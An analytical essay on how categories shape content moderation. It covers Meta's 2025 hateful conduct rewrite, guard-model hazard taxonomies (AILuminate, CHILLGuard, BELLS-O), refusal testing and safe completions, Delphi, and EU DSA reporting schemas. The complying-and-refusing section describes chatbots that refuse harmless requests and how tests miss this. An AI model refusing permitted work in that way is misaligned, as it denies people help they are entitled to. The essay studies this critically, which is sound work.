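By the end of 2024, the published policy of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, protected age only when an attack also mentioned another protected characteristic, so it prohibited insults to black children but not to children in general. The policy also gave "some protections" to unprotected traits such as occupation when an attack mentioned them together with a protected characteristic. This moved Meta part of the way towards protecting any group with at least one protected trait, though the policy did not specify how much protection an Indian taxi driver would get.

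Meta's current policy, *Hateful Conduct*, keeps these provisions, along with an exception in its more severe tier for attacks on people who make up less than half of a group. An attack on "radicalized" Muslims could still fall outside that tier if a reviewer took the word to mean a minority of Muslims.

### The rewrite of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its "hate speech" policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". The list of protected characteristics stayed the same. Meta mainly changed which attacks the policy banned, as these invented posts show.

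| Post | Published rules before | Published rules after |
|---|---|---|
| "Gay people are mentally ill" | Banned | Allowed |
| The same claim about a religious group | Banned | Banned |
| "Transgender people do not exist" | Banned | Allowed |
| "Women should not be soldiers" | Banned | Allowed |
| "Migrants are filth" | Banned | Allowed |
| "Migrants are rodents" | Banned | Banned |

The most disputed addition permits "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Meta cited political and religious debate, and the casual use of words like "weird". American psychiatrists had stopped listing homosexuality as a disorder half a century earlier, but the rule permits the allegation whether or not it is true. The rule treats gay and straight people alike, since users may call either abnormal. But it departs from the equal treatment that Facebook defended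 in 2017, because gay people have lost a protection from this insult that religious groups still have.

Moving an attack between categories can change who is protected from it. Meta's policy has two tiers of severity, and migrants are protected only under the first. According to The Intercept (2025), which obtained internal training material, Meta downgraded comparisons to filth or feces from hate speech to "insult", which falls in the second tier. Users still may not call a religious group filth, but migrants lost their protection from the word even though their own status did not change.

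Meta also deleted a sentence stating that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote offline violence. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) lists the deleted bans, based on a project that archives websites' terms. The list somewhat overstates the change. For example, it includes comparing Black people to farm equipment, which the policy still bans under harmful stereotypes.

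Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* that Zuckerberg, citing recent elections, said Meta would remove restrictions on topics like immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". Ben Leiner, a lecturer at the University of Virginia, called the change a way to win favour with the incoming Trump administration and cut moderation costs.

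Zuckerberg's reason, like the Library of Congress's appeal to usage, does not specify whose usage to follow. A Meta policy director later explained that the company wanted to let people say what others were saying in Congress and on the news. That aim is reasonable for American political debate, but it fits less well with the earlier defence of a single rule for a global community, because Meta applied the new permissions worldwide. The policy does tell users in the European Union how to request the removal of posts that may be illegal in their country.

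### The Oversight Board's decision

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but not its policy recommendations. *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (April 2025) ruled on two posts from 2024. One showed a woman confronting a transgender woman in a university bathroom. The other showed a transgender girl winning a school-age athletics race and named her. The captions called the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and the transgender girl a "boy who thinks he's a girl".

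The whole Board agreed that neither post broke the new hateful conduct policy, and a majority upheld Meta's decision to leave both up. Members disagreed about whether the posts had broken the old ban on denying the existence of a protected group. The majority thought a violation would need a more categorical claim, such as that nobody is transgender. A minority thought the captions rejected all transgender identities by presenting the two people's identities as delusions. The old wording could support either reading, so deleting it removed a source of uncertainty as well as a protection.

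The majority and minority also disagreed about harm. The majority found no likely or imminent incitement to violence and wanted a high threshold for restricting speech on a political question under debate. It argued that removing such posts drives people to other platforms, where they may meet only those who agree with them. The minority cited rising violence against transgender people and the large following of the account that posted the videos. It concluded that both posts contributed to an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence. Some members of the majority added that Meta would be free to adopt a stricter rule against misgendering but had no duty to do so.

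The athlete's case depended on another category, because Meta's separate bullying policy bans claims about a minor's gender identity unless the minor is a "voluntary public figure". Meta classified her as one partly because she had once spoken to a school newspaper, and said it would have found a violation if she were not in that category. The Board found the interview insufficient, but the majority still classified her as one because she had chosen to compete in a state championship. The minority objected that this left a child in her position to choose between giving up her sport and facing harassment.

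The Board also objected to the word "transgenderism" in the new permission, because it suggests that being transgender is an ideology rather than an identity. It asked Meta to use neutral terms, such as "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation". The change would make the policy's wording less insulting, but users could still call transgender people mentally ill. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, welcomed the criticism of the word but accused the Board of validating Meta's new approach.

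The Board said Meta had announced the January changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effects on human rights. In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), its page on the case, updated in June 2025, Meta said it had assessed the risks beforehand. On "transgenderism", Meta answered that clear rules sometimes need language that offends some people. That could justify quoting a slur in order to ban it, but the Board had offered a substitute that seems just as clear. In March 2026 Meta reported that it was still assessing whether the change was feasible, and the word remains in the policy.

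### Disputed evidence on the effects

In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that violent threats and hate aimed at members of Congress on Facebook had quadrupled after the January changes. Askhoma's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* reports that researchers chose the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers, collected nearly eight million comments from the six months before and after the changes, and used an AI system to find probable violations. Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600.

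The AI system looked for violations of Meta's current rules, so the increase consists of comments that Meta still bans. A change in enforcement that Meta announced at the same time is a likelier explanation than the rewrite of the rules. Meta began to use automated detection mainly for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and to rely on user reports for the rest.

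Even then, the fourfold increase could mean that Meta removed fewer threats, not that people wrote more, because scraping finds only comments that are still online. Suppose users wrote 10,000 threats in each period, and Meta removed 80% of them in the first and 20% in the second. The researchers would find 2,000 and then 8,000. Politicians who read the comments would still see four times as many threats. A new administration also took office in January 2025, and a comparison of two periods cannot separate the effects of that political change from the effects of anything Meta did. According to Wirebyte, Meta said it could not address the report's claims because it had not received the report in advance.

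Meta gave a fuller rebuttal in July 2026 to an Australian royal commission on antisemitism. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that the commission showed Benjamin Good, a Meta policy director, the company's removal figures. Facebook had removed 5.8 million items as hate speech in the last three months of 2024 but acted on only 1.2 million as hateful conduct between July and September 2025, a fall of 79%. Asked for a plausible explanation, Good said "I truly don't know". He denied that the changes had increased antisemitic content and said they were meant to reduce wrongful removals. Jewish users had told him that Facebook was deleting their posts against antisemitism.

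The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had reported in April that Instagram failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content the League's researchers flagged. This is evidence against relying on user reports, though the researchers chose what to flag and may define hateful content more broadly than Meta does.

Removals could have fallen because Facebook had fewer hateful posts, removed fewer posts by mistake or missed more violations. The narrower definition could also explain the fall, because the two totals count different things. To measure the effect of the new definition, Meta could ask reviewers to judge the same sample of posts under both versions of its policy. Statistical offices do something similar when the International Classification of Diseases changes, classifying the same deaths under both versions.

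## Hazard lists and permitted responses for language models

Meta's policy covers what people post, but chatbots also produce text that someone may want to block. Developers often use a guard model to do this. It can flag only the hazards on its list, which is called a hazard taxonomy. Many safety tests sort the chatbot's own responses into only two categories, complying and refusing.

If a user asks a chatbot how to pick a neighbour's lock, the application passes the question to the guard together with the hazard list, which gives each hazard a code and a definition. The guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the code of the hazard it found, such as S2 for non-violent crimes. The application then follows its own rule, such as blocking the message or only logging it. If the question gets through, the guard can check the chatbot's answer in the same way.

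Meta's Llama Guard established this design in 2023, as da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. Llama Guard is a language model that reads the hazard list as part of its input, so a developer can use a different list without retraining it. But it learned from examples labelled under its own list, so it may apply an unfamiliar one less reliably.

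### The twelve hazards of AILuminate

The hazard codes in Llama Guard 3 (2024) follow a list from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics. MLCommons uses the current version of its list in AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots from "Poor" to "Excellent". *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sorts the 12 hazards into three groups.

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
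| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; hate; defamation; privacy; intellectual property |
| Contextual | Specialised advice (medical, legal, financial, electoral); sexual content |

Contextual hazards are those a developer may leave out. For example, erotic writing could be the whole purpose of one chatbot but unacceptable in one made for children.

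The definitions contain many smaller judgments. A chatbot may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. It may encourage smoking or extreme sports, because injury is not the aim, but it may not encourage disordered eating. It may demean people for their profession or politics, but not for their "sensitive, personal characteristics". It may repeat a damaging falsehood about someone who has been dead for at least 25 years but not about a living person, and the definition does not cover people who died less than 25 years ago.

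*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how the first version of the list was made. A small group drafted it over ten weeks, with comments from weekly meetings of a larger working group. They interviewed 12 experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies. A hazard had to meet at least one of three criteria: countries widely recognise the activity as illegal, it poses especially high risks to society, or it poses such risks to individuals. Anyone can check the first against legal codes, but the other two require a judgment about which risks are high enough. The first also left room for argument, since the 2024 list counted prostitution as a sex-related crime although some countries permit it. The examples in the current version no longer mention prostitution.

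The working group chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the team, though multilingual, wrote the guidelines in line with American cultural norms and held no public comment period.

AILuminate also leaves some hazards out. Peter Mattson, one of the working group's chairs, told AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) that it covers "product safety", by which he meant hazards from or to the users of AI systems. That excludes economic disruption and systems that act too independently. Ghosh and colleagues class environmental impact as "untestable". Bias is missing because it may only show over a long conversation or many separate ones, while the benchmark tests single questions and answers, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. These reasons are practical and don't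 imply that bias matters less than copyright, but a buyer who sees only the grade "Very Good" learns nothing about bias. MLCommons has supported early work on a bias test, which so far covers stereotypes about men and women in American English.

The way the list divides hazards also affects the overall grade. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, so every hazard has the same weight. A chatbot that gives 60 bad answers has a violation rate of 0.5%, whether they are all about weapons or all about copyright. Three of the 12 hazards concern sex, so sex accounts for a quarter of the prompts. If MLCommons merged those three into one and kept 1,000 prompts per hazard, the share would fall to a tenth. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, but it intends the overall grade for non-experts deciding whether to buy or release a system.

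### China's thirty-one risks

CHILLGuard is a guard model for Chinese text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CHILLGuard* that existing guards reflect Western norms and neglect Chinese regulations. Their taxonomy has five groups and 31 subcategories.

| Group | Subcategories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power; damaging the national image; promoting terrorism |
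| Discriminatory content | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets |
| Infringement of others' rights | 7 | Endangering health; invading privacy; harming a reputation |
| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate content; content that does not help the user |

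Yu and colleagues base CHILLGuard's list on Chinese laws and regulations, whereas ImageNet's developers took their labels from a dictionary. The list's 31 items also match, one for one, those in an appendix to a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. An earlier draft by SAC/TC260, under the same title, already listed 31 risks.

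Universities, state bodies and companies drafted the standard. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but no consumer or civil-society groups. The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks. Its recommended test gives more weight to the first two groups of risks, which include incitement to separatism, with at least 50 questions for each risk. Each of the other risks, such as invasion of privacy, has at least 20.

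### A political request and a medical one

A request for an essay arguing that the government has failed and its leaders should resign fits none of AILuminate's hazards. The hate category permits attacks on people's politics, and the defamation category covers only verifiable falsehoods about living people. The 2024 version of the list also explicitly excluded harm to institutions such as "the American government" from violent crime.

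If the government in question is China's, CHILLGuard's subcategories for inciting subversion of state power and damaging the national image might apply. Neither requires the text to be false, so an essay that uses accurate statistics could still count as damaging the national image. Under the Chinese standard, however, models should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal or "unhealthy" content, and should answer all others. Developers must also keep a set of questions that the model should not refuse, including some about China's political system and image.

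The names of the subcategories do not show where acceptable criticism ends. For CHILLGuard's data, language models largely determined that boundary. Four models from Chinese organisations voted on whether each text was safe, and a fifth, from DeepSeek, broke ties and assigned the subcategories.

A company offering a chatbot in China must follow Chinese rules, so a guard without these categories would be of limited use to it. A critic could reply that filing political criticism under "safety" makes censorship look like a technical matter. AILuminate's lack of such a category is also a value judgment, in favour of free expression, and MLCommons applies it beyond the United States. MLCommons now offers the benchmark in English, French and Chinese with the same 12 hazards, so a chatbot could earn a high grade in Chinese and still fail China's standard.

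In the medical request, a parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a six-year-old with a fever. The next table applies the written definitions to four possible answers.

| Answer | AILuminate | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose, with advice to check with a doctor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Correct dose, no disclaimer | Violation | Acceptable |
| Dangerously high dose, with a disclaimer | Acceptable | Violation |
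| "I can't help with medical questions" | Acceptable | Possible violation |

AILuminate's rule for specialised advice depends on whether the answer includes a disclaimer. Under its guidelines, annotators check for advice and a disclaimer, regardless of whether the advice appears to be true. They can do this without medical training, which is an advantage when a test produces 12,000 answers. But the only answer in the table that could poison the child passes under this rule. Ghosh and colleagues do list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that AILuminate does not cover.

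The Chinese list has a subcategory for content that seriously contradicts science or "mainstream cognition", and another for endangering someone's health. It also treats content that fails to help the user as a risk, so a refusal could count against a medical service. These categories are closer to what the parent needs, but they are harder to apply because someone has to know the right dose. A rule against contradicting "mainstream cognition" could also exclude a minority view that later proves correct.

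### Scoring a guard against another list

Yu and colleagues used their own categories to test other guards and reported F1 scores out of 100. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.9 on inciting subversion and 9.9 on the subcategory that includes damaging the national image. CHILLGuard's largest version scored 90.0 and 88.9. Llama Guard has no category for either risk, but Yu and colleagues describe low scores like these as serious deficiencies. Gender classifiers with two labels similarly scored zero on non-binary people because they had no label for them.

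The missing categories do not fully explain Llama Guard's results, since it scored only 45.4 on promoting terrorism, which its own list covers. It handles Chinese reasonably well, scoring 78.5 and 77.1 on two other Chinese collections. It more likely struggled because many of CHILLGuard's examples hide their meaning behind puns, allusions and irony. CHILLGuard had trained on such examples from the same source as the test.

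Even using only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" is a choice. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third, "controversial", which users can count as safe (the loose setting) or unsafe (the strict one). On CHILLGuard's test, Qwen3Guard's largest version scored 52.4 under the loose setting and 77.4 under the strict one. The model and the text were the same, so the 25-point difference came entirely from counting "controversial" as unsafe instead of safe.

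Other developers have found the same disagreement between lists. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on another Alibaba guard, says its developers combined examples from many public collections and relabelled them under one taxonomy. Some examples changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse, and the developers discarded contradictory ones, about a tenth of the data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard with 46 written policies and 2,940 subcategories, compared with roughly 9 to 14 categories in earlier open guards. Its developers examined prompts labelled harmful that the guard seemed to have missed, and concluded that most were mislabelled in the tests. They may be right, but they were judging their own product, and a prompt labelled harmful under one policy can look mislabelled under another policy that permits it.

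### Seven categories instead of twelve

Moral distinctions can also disappear for engineering reasons. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues wanted a guard model that runs on an ordinary processor, without the expensive graphics chips that larger guards need. They used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts from public collections and trained much smaller models to reproduce its labels. They also merged AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven categories.

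| New category | AILuminate hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons |
| Hate and defamation | Hate; defamation |
| Sexual content | Sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; sexual content |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Sensitive information | Privacy; intellectual property; company secrets (added) |
| Harmful advice | Specialised advice; other harmful advice (added) |
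| Illicit acts | Non-violent crimes |

They give two reasons for merging hazards. Some, including child sexual exploitation and weapons, had too little public data to support a separate category. Others shared features that a classifier could use to detect them. Hate and defamation, for example, both attack an identifiable target, while privacy and intellectual property both involve information that should not leak.

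Content that looks similar to a classifier may be very different morally. The merged "sexual content" category contains both erotica about adults, which AILuminate allows developers to permit, and the sexual abuse of children, which it never allows. If the owner of a site for adult fiction switched the category off, the guard would stop reporting both. The developers specify that child abuse material should always receive the maximum severity, which might let the owner separate the two by score. The category code alone does not distinguish them, so when the developers translate their results back into AILuminate's codes, one "sexual content" flag expands into all three original hazards.

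There is still a good case for the merger. One of the small models classifies a request in about 24 milliseconds, whereas the larger guards take seconds on the same kind of hardware. An organisation that cannot afford faster hardware may otherwise have no guard at all. A separate category that the classifier could seldom recognise would also give false reassurance. And the developers did not merge every category with little data, since they kept self-harm separate.

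A shortage of data is a poor indicator of how much a hazard matters. People have good reasons not to publish examples of child abuse or instructions for weapons, so some of the most serious hazards are among the hardest to collect examples for.

### BELLS-O and the European Code of Practice

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) built a test for guard systems. They wrote 30 prompts by hand for nearly every kind of harm, but declined on ethical grounds to write any about harm to minors and relied more on machine-generated prompts for that category.

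BELLS-O compares 33 systems from 17 developers and has 11 categories. Three of the categories (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation) come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which tells developers how they can meet some of their duties under the AI Act. The other eight, drawn from a review of earlier taxonomies, are harm to minors, hate speech, illegal activities, integrity and quality, physical harm, privacy, self-harm and sexual content.

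AILuminate has no separate category for harmful manipulation, and BELLS-O has none for defamation or intellectual property. Waibl and colleagues also omitted one of the Code's four risks, loss of control over an AI system, from BELLS-O as not applicable to testing guards. That is reasonable for a test of whether single messages or answers are harmful, but a good result on BELLS-O covers only the other three risks.

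Waibl and colleagues rejected some existing taxonomies as lopsided, such as those with several categories for cyberattacks but a single one for assault, drug offences and harassment. BELLS-O has 100 harmful prompts per category, so a list with four kinds of cyberattack would have given that subject four times the weight of a subject with only one category.

The best systems detected 93% to 96% of the harmful prompts. But like UCF-Crime, BELLS-O leaves out unclear examples, so these scores are weak evidence of how the systems would handle requests like the political essay, where the two lists disagree.

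### Complying and refusing

Tests of chatbots, as opposed to guards, often label each response as complying or refusing. A chatbot should refuse a request for bomb instructions and comply with a request for a cake recipe. If a test contains only harmful requests, a chatbot can get the top score by refusing everything. A chatbot that answered all of AILuminate's prompts with "I can't help with that" would have no violations and earn the grade "Excellent". MLCommons concedes that a system could produce no hazards and nothing useful, but believes such a system would be an outlier.

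*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* acknowledges that refusing harmless requests can restrict free expression. The benchmark team had harmless prompts that could have measured such refusals, but lacked the resources to judge the answers.

To measure over-refusal, someone has to label a second set of requests as ones the chatbot should answer. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the chatbot refuses.

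Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. One chatbot refuses all 200, and another refuses 95 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones. The first looks better if the developer scores only the responses to harmful requests, but its over-refusal rate is 100%, compared with 5% for the second.

Guard models can also flag harmless prompts. da Cruz Filho and colleagues set aside 600 harmless prompts for testing because the public tests they used contained only harmful ones. Their smallest text-generating model flagged 3.8% of the harmless prompts, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8%. China's standard calls for developers to have at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not.

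Someone still has to decide which requests belong in which set. A question about how many painkillers are dangerous could come from a worried parent or from a person thinking of suicide. If a test with two labels allows only one correct response to the question, it will treat one of these people wrongly. Two labels also hide differences between answers, since a chatbot might decline to give a number but explain the symptoms of an overdose and whom to call. XSTest has a third label, partial refusal, for answers that fall between the two.

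### Safe completions

OpenAI's earlier models had learned to judge from a request whether to comply fully or refuse outright. The company moved away from this approach in its 2025 paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, in which Yuan Yuan and colleagues argued that it works badly for dual-use subjects such as biology and computer security, where the same question can come from a student or an attacker. A chatbot may answer in full if it judges the user to be honest, but otherwise it gives no help at all.

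The new method judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The chatbot can answer directly, give a safe completion (such as a general explanation without dangerous details), or refuse and suggest an alternative. During training, each answer receives a score for helpfulness and another for safety, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The following scores, for answers to a question about how a particular poison works, are invented.

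| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making it | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation and first aid | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero gets a combined score of zero, however helpful it is. A training method that labelled the question "refuse" would have ranked the second answer above the third.

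OpenAI used safe-completion training in GPT-5. The researchers compared GPT-5 with the earlier model o3, and ran a controlled experiment comparing the method with refusal training. They report that safe-completion training made models safer, especially on dual-use requests, and considerably more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe. The controlled experiment is better evidence for the method because GPT-5 and o3 differed in many other ways.

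This is an improvement on two labels, but OpenAI's content policy still determined what counted as safe. A chatbot trained the same way under the Chinese list could learn to discuss a protest in general terms and leave out the criticism. Users would be less likely to notice this than a refusal, because the answer might not show that anything was missing.

### Delphi's moral verdicts

In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system designed to give moral judgments. A user typed in a situation, and Delphi responded with a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". Each verdict belonged to one of three classes: good, bad or discretionary. Delphi could also agree or disagree with a moral statement, or choose the more acceptable of two actions.

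Liwei Jiang and colleagues built Delphi and trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* reports that human raters agreed with up to 92.1% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time. Delphi could take some account of context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, but killing one to save a child as acceptable.

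Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised Delphi in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They mainly objected that Delphi learned what some people had said about short descriptions of situations, but presented the result as a judgment about what is right. A view is not correct just because most people hold it, and combining judgments into one verdict hides the views of people who disagree. They also objected that a system like this cannot be held to account for its judgments as a person can.

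The 92.1% figure measures agreement with human raters, so it is not an answer to these objections. A system trained to predict 1950s opinion could have scored as highly by calling homosexuality wrong.

Jiang and colleagues said they aimed to model people's moral judgments, and warned users not to take advice from Delphi. Such research can be useful, for instance to find where a language model departs from common opinion. But "it's wrong" reads as a verdict on the act, and "most of the people we asked would disapprove" would have described the evidence better. The class "discretionary" does not solve this, because it means that an act is morally optional or neutral and does not show whether people disagree.

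### Guards that read the operator's policy

One proposed remedy for fixed hazard lists is to let the operator, the organisation running a website or app, write its own. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that anyone can download. The operator gives the model a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy before giving a verdict. The operator can change the policy without retraining the model.

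YuFeng-XGuard has a default list of 28 categories, but an operator can write an instruction that adds a category or widens or narrows an existing one. To train it to follow such instructions, the developers had another language model invent changes to the policy for each training example. The correct label then depended on the policy, so the guard could not rely on memorising which texts were unsafe.

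Such guards solve some of the problems with a shared list. A clinic could allow detailed answers about doses, and a news site could state that criticism of governments is acceptable. An operator can also publish its policy so that readers can challenge it.

They also have drawbacks. OpenAI has said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks, and that reasoning about every text takes time and computing power. Results also become harder to compare across systems, which is partly why da Cruz Filho and colleagues adopted MLCommons' list rather than a home-made taxonomy. Countries share the International Classification of Diseases for the same reason.

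A written policy leaves gaps, too. An operator who bans "medical misinformation" without defining it leaves the model to decide whether a new and disputed treatment counts. The same thing happened when five language models had to interpret the undefined term "mandatory requirement" in the sales documents. Many operators may also write no policy and keep the default categories. YuFeng-XGuard's defaults include promoting "extreme selfishness" and inciting "illegal assemblies", the second of which falls under "social disruption".

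The remedy moves the choice of categories from the guard's developer to the operator, which may or may not give more people a say. Thousands of operators could write policies, where previously a few companies and standards bodies wrote the lists. But the people whose messages the guard checks are usually not operators. An employer could instruct a guard to flag any office chat message that encourages colleagues to join a union, without needing a category approved by MLCommons or Meta. Staff might never see the policy. The employer could invite them to help write it, as some developers have invited the public to help write rules for chatbots, but the technology doesn't require this.

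Operators are not always free to choose the categories either. China's standard calls for classifiers that cover all 31 of its risks, so a company following it could add categories to a guard like YuFeng-XGuard but could not remove the one for damaging the national image.

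## Forms for reporting moderation decisions and AI incidents

People who oversee online platforms and AI systems rarely see individual decisions or failures directly, so they mostly rely on reports. Whoever designs the report form chooses its schema, which sets what a company must state, which answers it may give and what it can leave blank. If the form has no field for something, overseers will find it hard to count later.

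### The EU's statement of reasons

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's law on online platforms. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must send the user a statement of reasons. The platform must also submit the statement to a public database, which the EU opened in September 2023. The European Commission, which runs the database, reports that 367 platforms submitted 3.8 billion statements in a recent six-month period.

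For privacy reasons, the statements leave out the post itself, so researchers depend on what the platform enters. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists every field, and the main ones are below.

| Field | Permitted answers | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Illegal content; content against the platform's terms | Yes |
| Category | One of 16, such as "Violence" or "Scams and/or fraud" | Yes |
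| Additional categories and keywords | Fixed lists | No |
| Also illegal? (if removed under the terms) | Yes; no | No |
| Automated detection | Yes; no | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully; partially; not automated | Yes |
| Facts and circumstances | Free text, up to 5,000 characters | Yes |
| Explanation of the ground | Free text, up to 2,000 characters | Yes |

The schema has no field for whether the user appealed or the platform reversed its decision, so a wrongful removal looks the same as a justified one.

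### Two truthful reports of one comment

Suppose a user comments on a photograph of a local councillor that someone should slap her until she resigns. Software flags the comment and recommends removing it, and a moderator agrees. The platform could defend either of two reports of this decision.

| Field | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Illegal content | Against the platform's terms |
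| Category | Cyber violence against women | Violence |
| Automated decision | Partially | Not automated |
| Explanation | Cites a law against threats | Cites the platform's rule on violence |

The first report treats the councillor's sex as relevant and counts the software's recommendation as part of the decision. The second leaves out her sex and attributes the decision to the moderator alone. If the platform removes 1,000 comments like this in a month, the first approach adds 1,000 to each of the totals for illegal content, cyber violence against women and partially automated decisions. The second adds 1,000 to "Violence" and nothing to those three. A regulator comparing two platforms that used different approaches might conclude that women faced much more abuse on one of them.

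Platforms have differed in whether they report moderated content as illegal or as a breach of their own terms. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of the database's early months, found that X classified the content as illegal in every decision it reported. Across the whole database, however, more than 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms, according to an estimate from earlier research cited in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026).

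Platforms have a practical reason to cite their terms, because laws vary between EU countries while a platform can apply one set of terms everywhere. But a regulator cannot tell from the 99.8% figure whether almost all the removed content was legal or whether platforms avoided the legal question. The "also illegal?" field could distinguish these cases, but it is optional.

### How often platforms give broad answers

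The residual category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", comes first in the Commission's ranking of reported violations, which gives no percentages. Ranucci and colleagues treat the 99.8% figure as if it measured use of this category, but the form records the ground for a decision and the category of violation in separate fields. A platform can cite its terms as the ground and still choose "Violence" as the category.

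Their own study compares the database's categories with platforms' rules. They collected 447 policy documents from 31 large services and had GPT-4.1 match each passage to the categories. The residual category received 1,330 of the 6,225 matches, or 21.4%, and was the only one to appear for all 31 services. The model often assigned it together with a specific category, including 352 times with scams and 313 times with intellectual property.

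These counts are weak evidence. One of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand and agreed with only about 30% of the categories the model had assigned. For the residual category, agreement was 12%. Ranucci and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on the schema itself. Anything a platform's terms prohibit also violates those terms, so a prohibited scam fits both "Scams and/or fraud" and the residual category, and the platform has no rule for choosing between them. The word "other" suggests that the specific category should come first, but the residual category's keywords make this less clear. For instance, they include "Age-specific restrictions", although "Protection of minors" also has a keyword for age restrictions.

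The same 16 categories apply to shops, social networks and an encyclopedia. The model matched Wikipedia's rules to only two of the 14 specific categories, compared with 12 for the median service. Ranucci and colleagues suggest different lists for different kinds of service, which would describe each service better but make services harder to compare.

Platforms could add detail in the optional fields but seldom do. Ranucci and colleagues cite one study that found nearly half of the platforms supplied nothing meaningful beyond the minimum category label, and another that found the free-text explanations were often formulaic. The German civil rights group GFF argues in a complaint about YouTube that a standard reply that refers only generally to the terms does not meet the law's requirement for a clear and specific statement.

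The totals are also easy to misread because a few marketplaces dominate them. Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that reorganises the data, reports that Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. The Commission's front page reports that 43% of all decisions were fully automated, but that figure may reflect how platforms handle shopping listings more than how they treat political speech.

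### The revision of July 2025

On 1 July 2025, the Commission changed the schema to match new EU rules on transparency reports. It dropped two of the 14 old categories, "Pornography or sexualized content" and "Non-consensual behaviour", and added four:

- Consumer information infringements
- Cyber violence
- Cyber violence against women
- Type of alleged illegal content not specified by the notifier

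The last addition separates complaints that lack information from violations that fit no named category. The International Classification of Diseases makes the same distinction between "unspecified" and "other".

The Commission also renamed the category "Scope of platform service" to "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Adult sexual material is now a keyword under this heading, as a 2026 report by the telecoms company GlobalConnect shows. A platform that removed 1,000 pornographic videos a month before and after the change could have reported them under "Pornography" in June and under "Other violation" in July. A researcher who looked only at categories would see pornography disappear and unexplained violations rise, although the platform had done nothing differently. The keyword would show that the category had changed, but platforms don't have to include it.

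Some of the other changes reduced detail. The new schema replaces the separate keywords for misinformation, disinformation and foreign manipulation of information with a single keyword, so researchers can no longer use the keywords to separate honest mistakes from organised deception. Platforms may have found the distinction hard to apply, since it depends on what the person posting knew.

Other parts of the schema became more detailed. The new categories and keywords separate online abuse of women from other abuse, which could help a government measure how common it is. Abuse of migrants or disabled people has no equivalent category. Platforms may also struggle to use the new category consistently, because their own rules rarely mention the victim's sex. In the study by Ranucci and colleagues, 18 of the 19 passages that the model matched to "Cyber violence against women" also matched "Cyber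 violence".

The Commission published a mapping between the old and new labels and left earlier statements under the old schema. The mapping helps with renamed categories, but where keywords were merged, it cannot recover the distinctions between them.

### What counts as a serious AI incident

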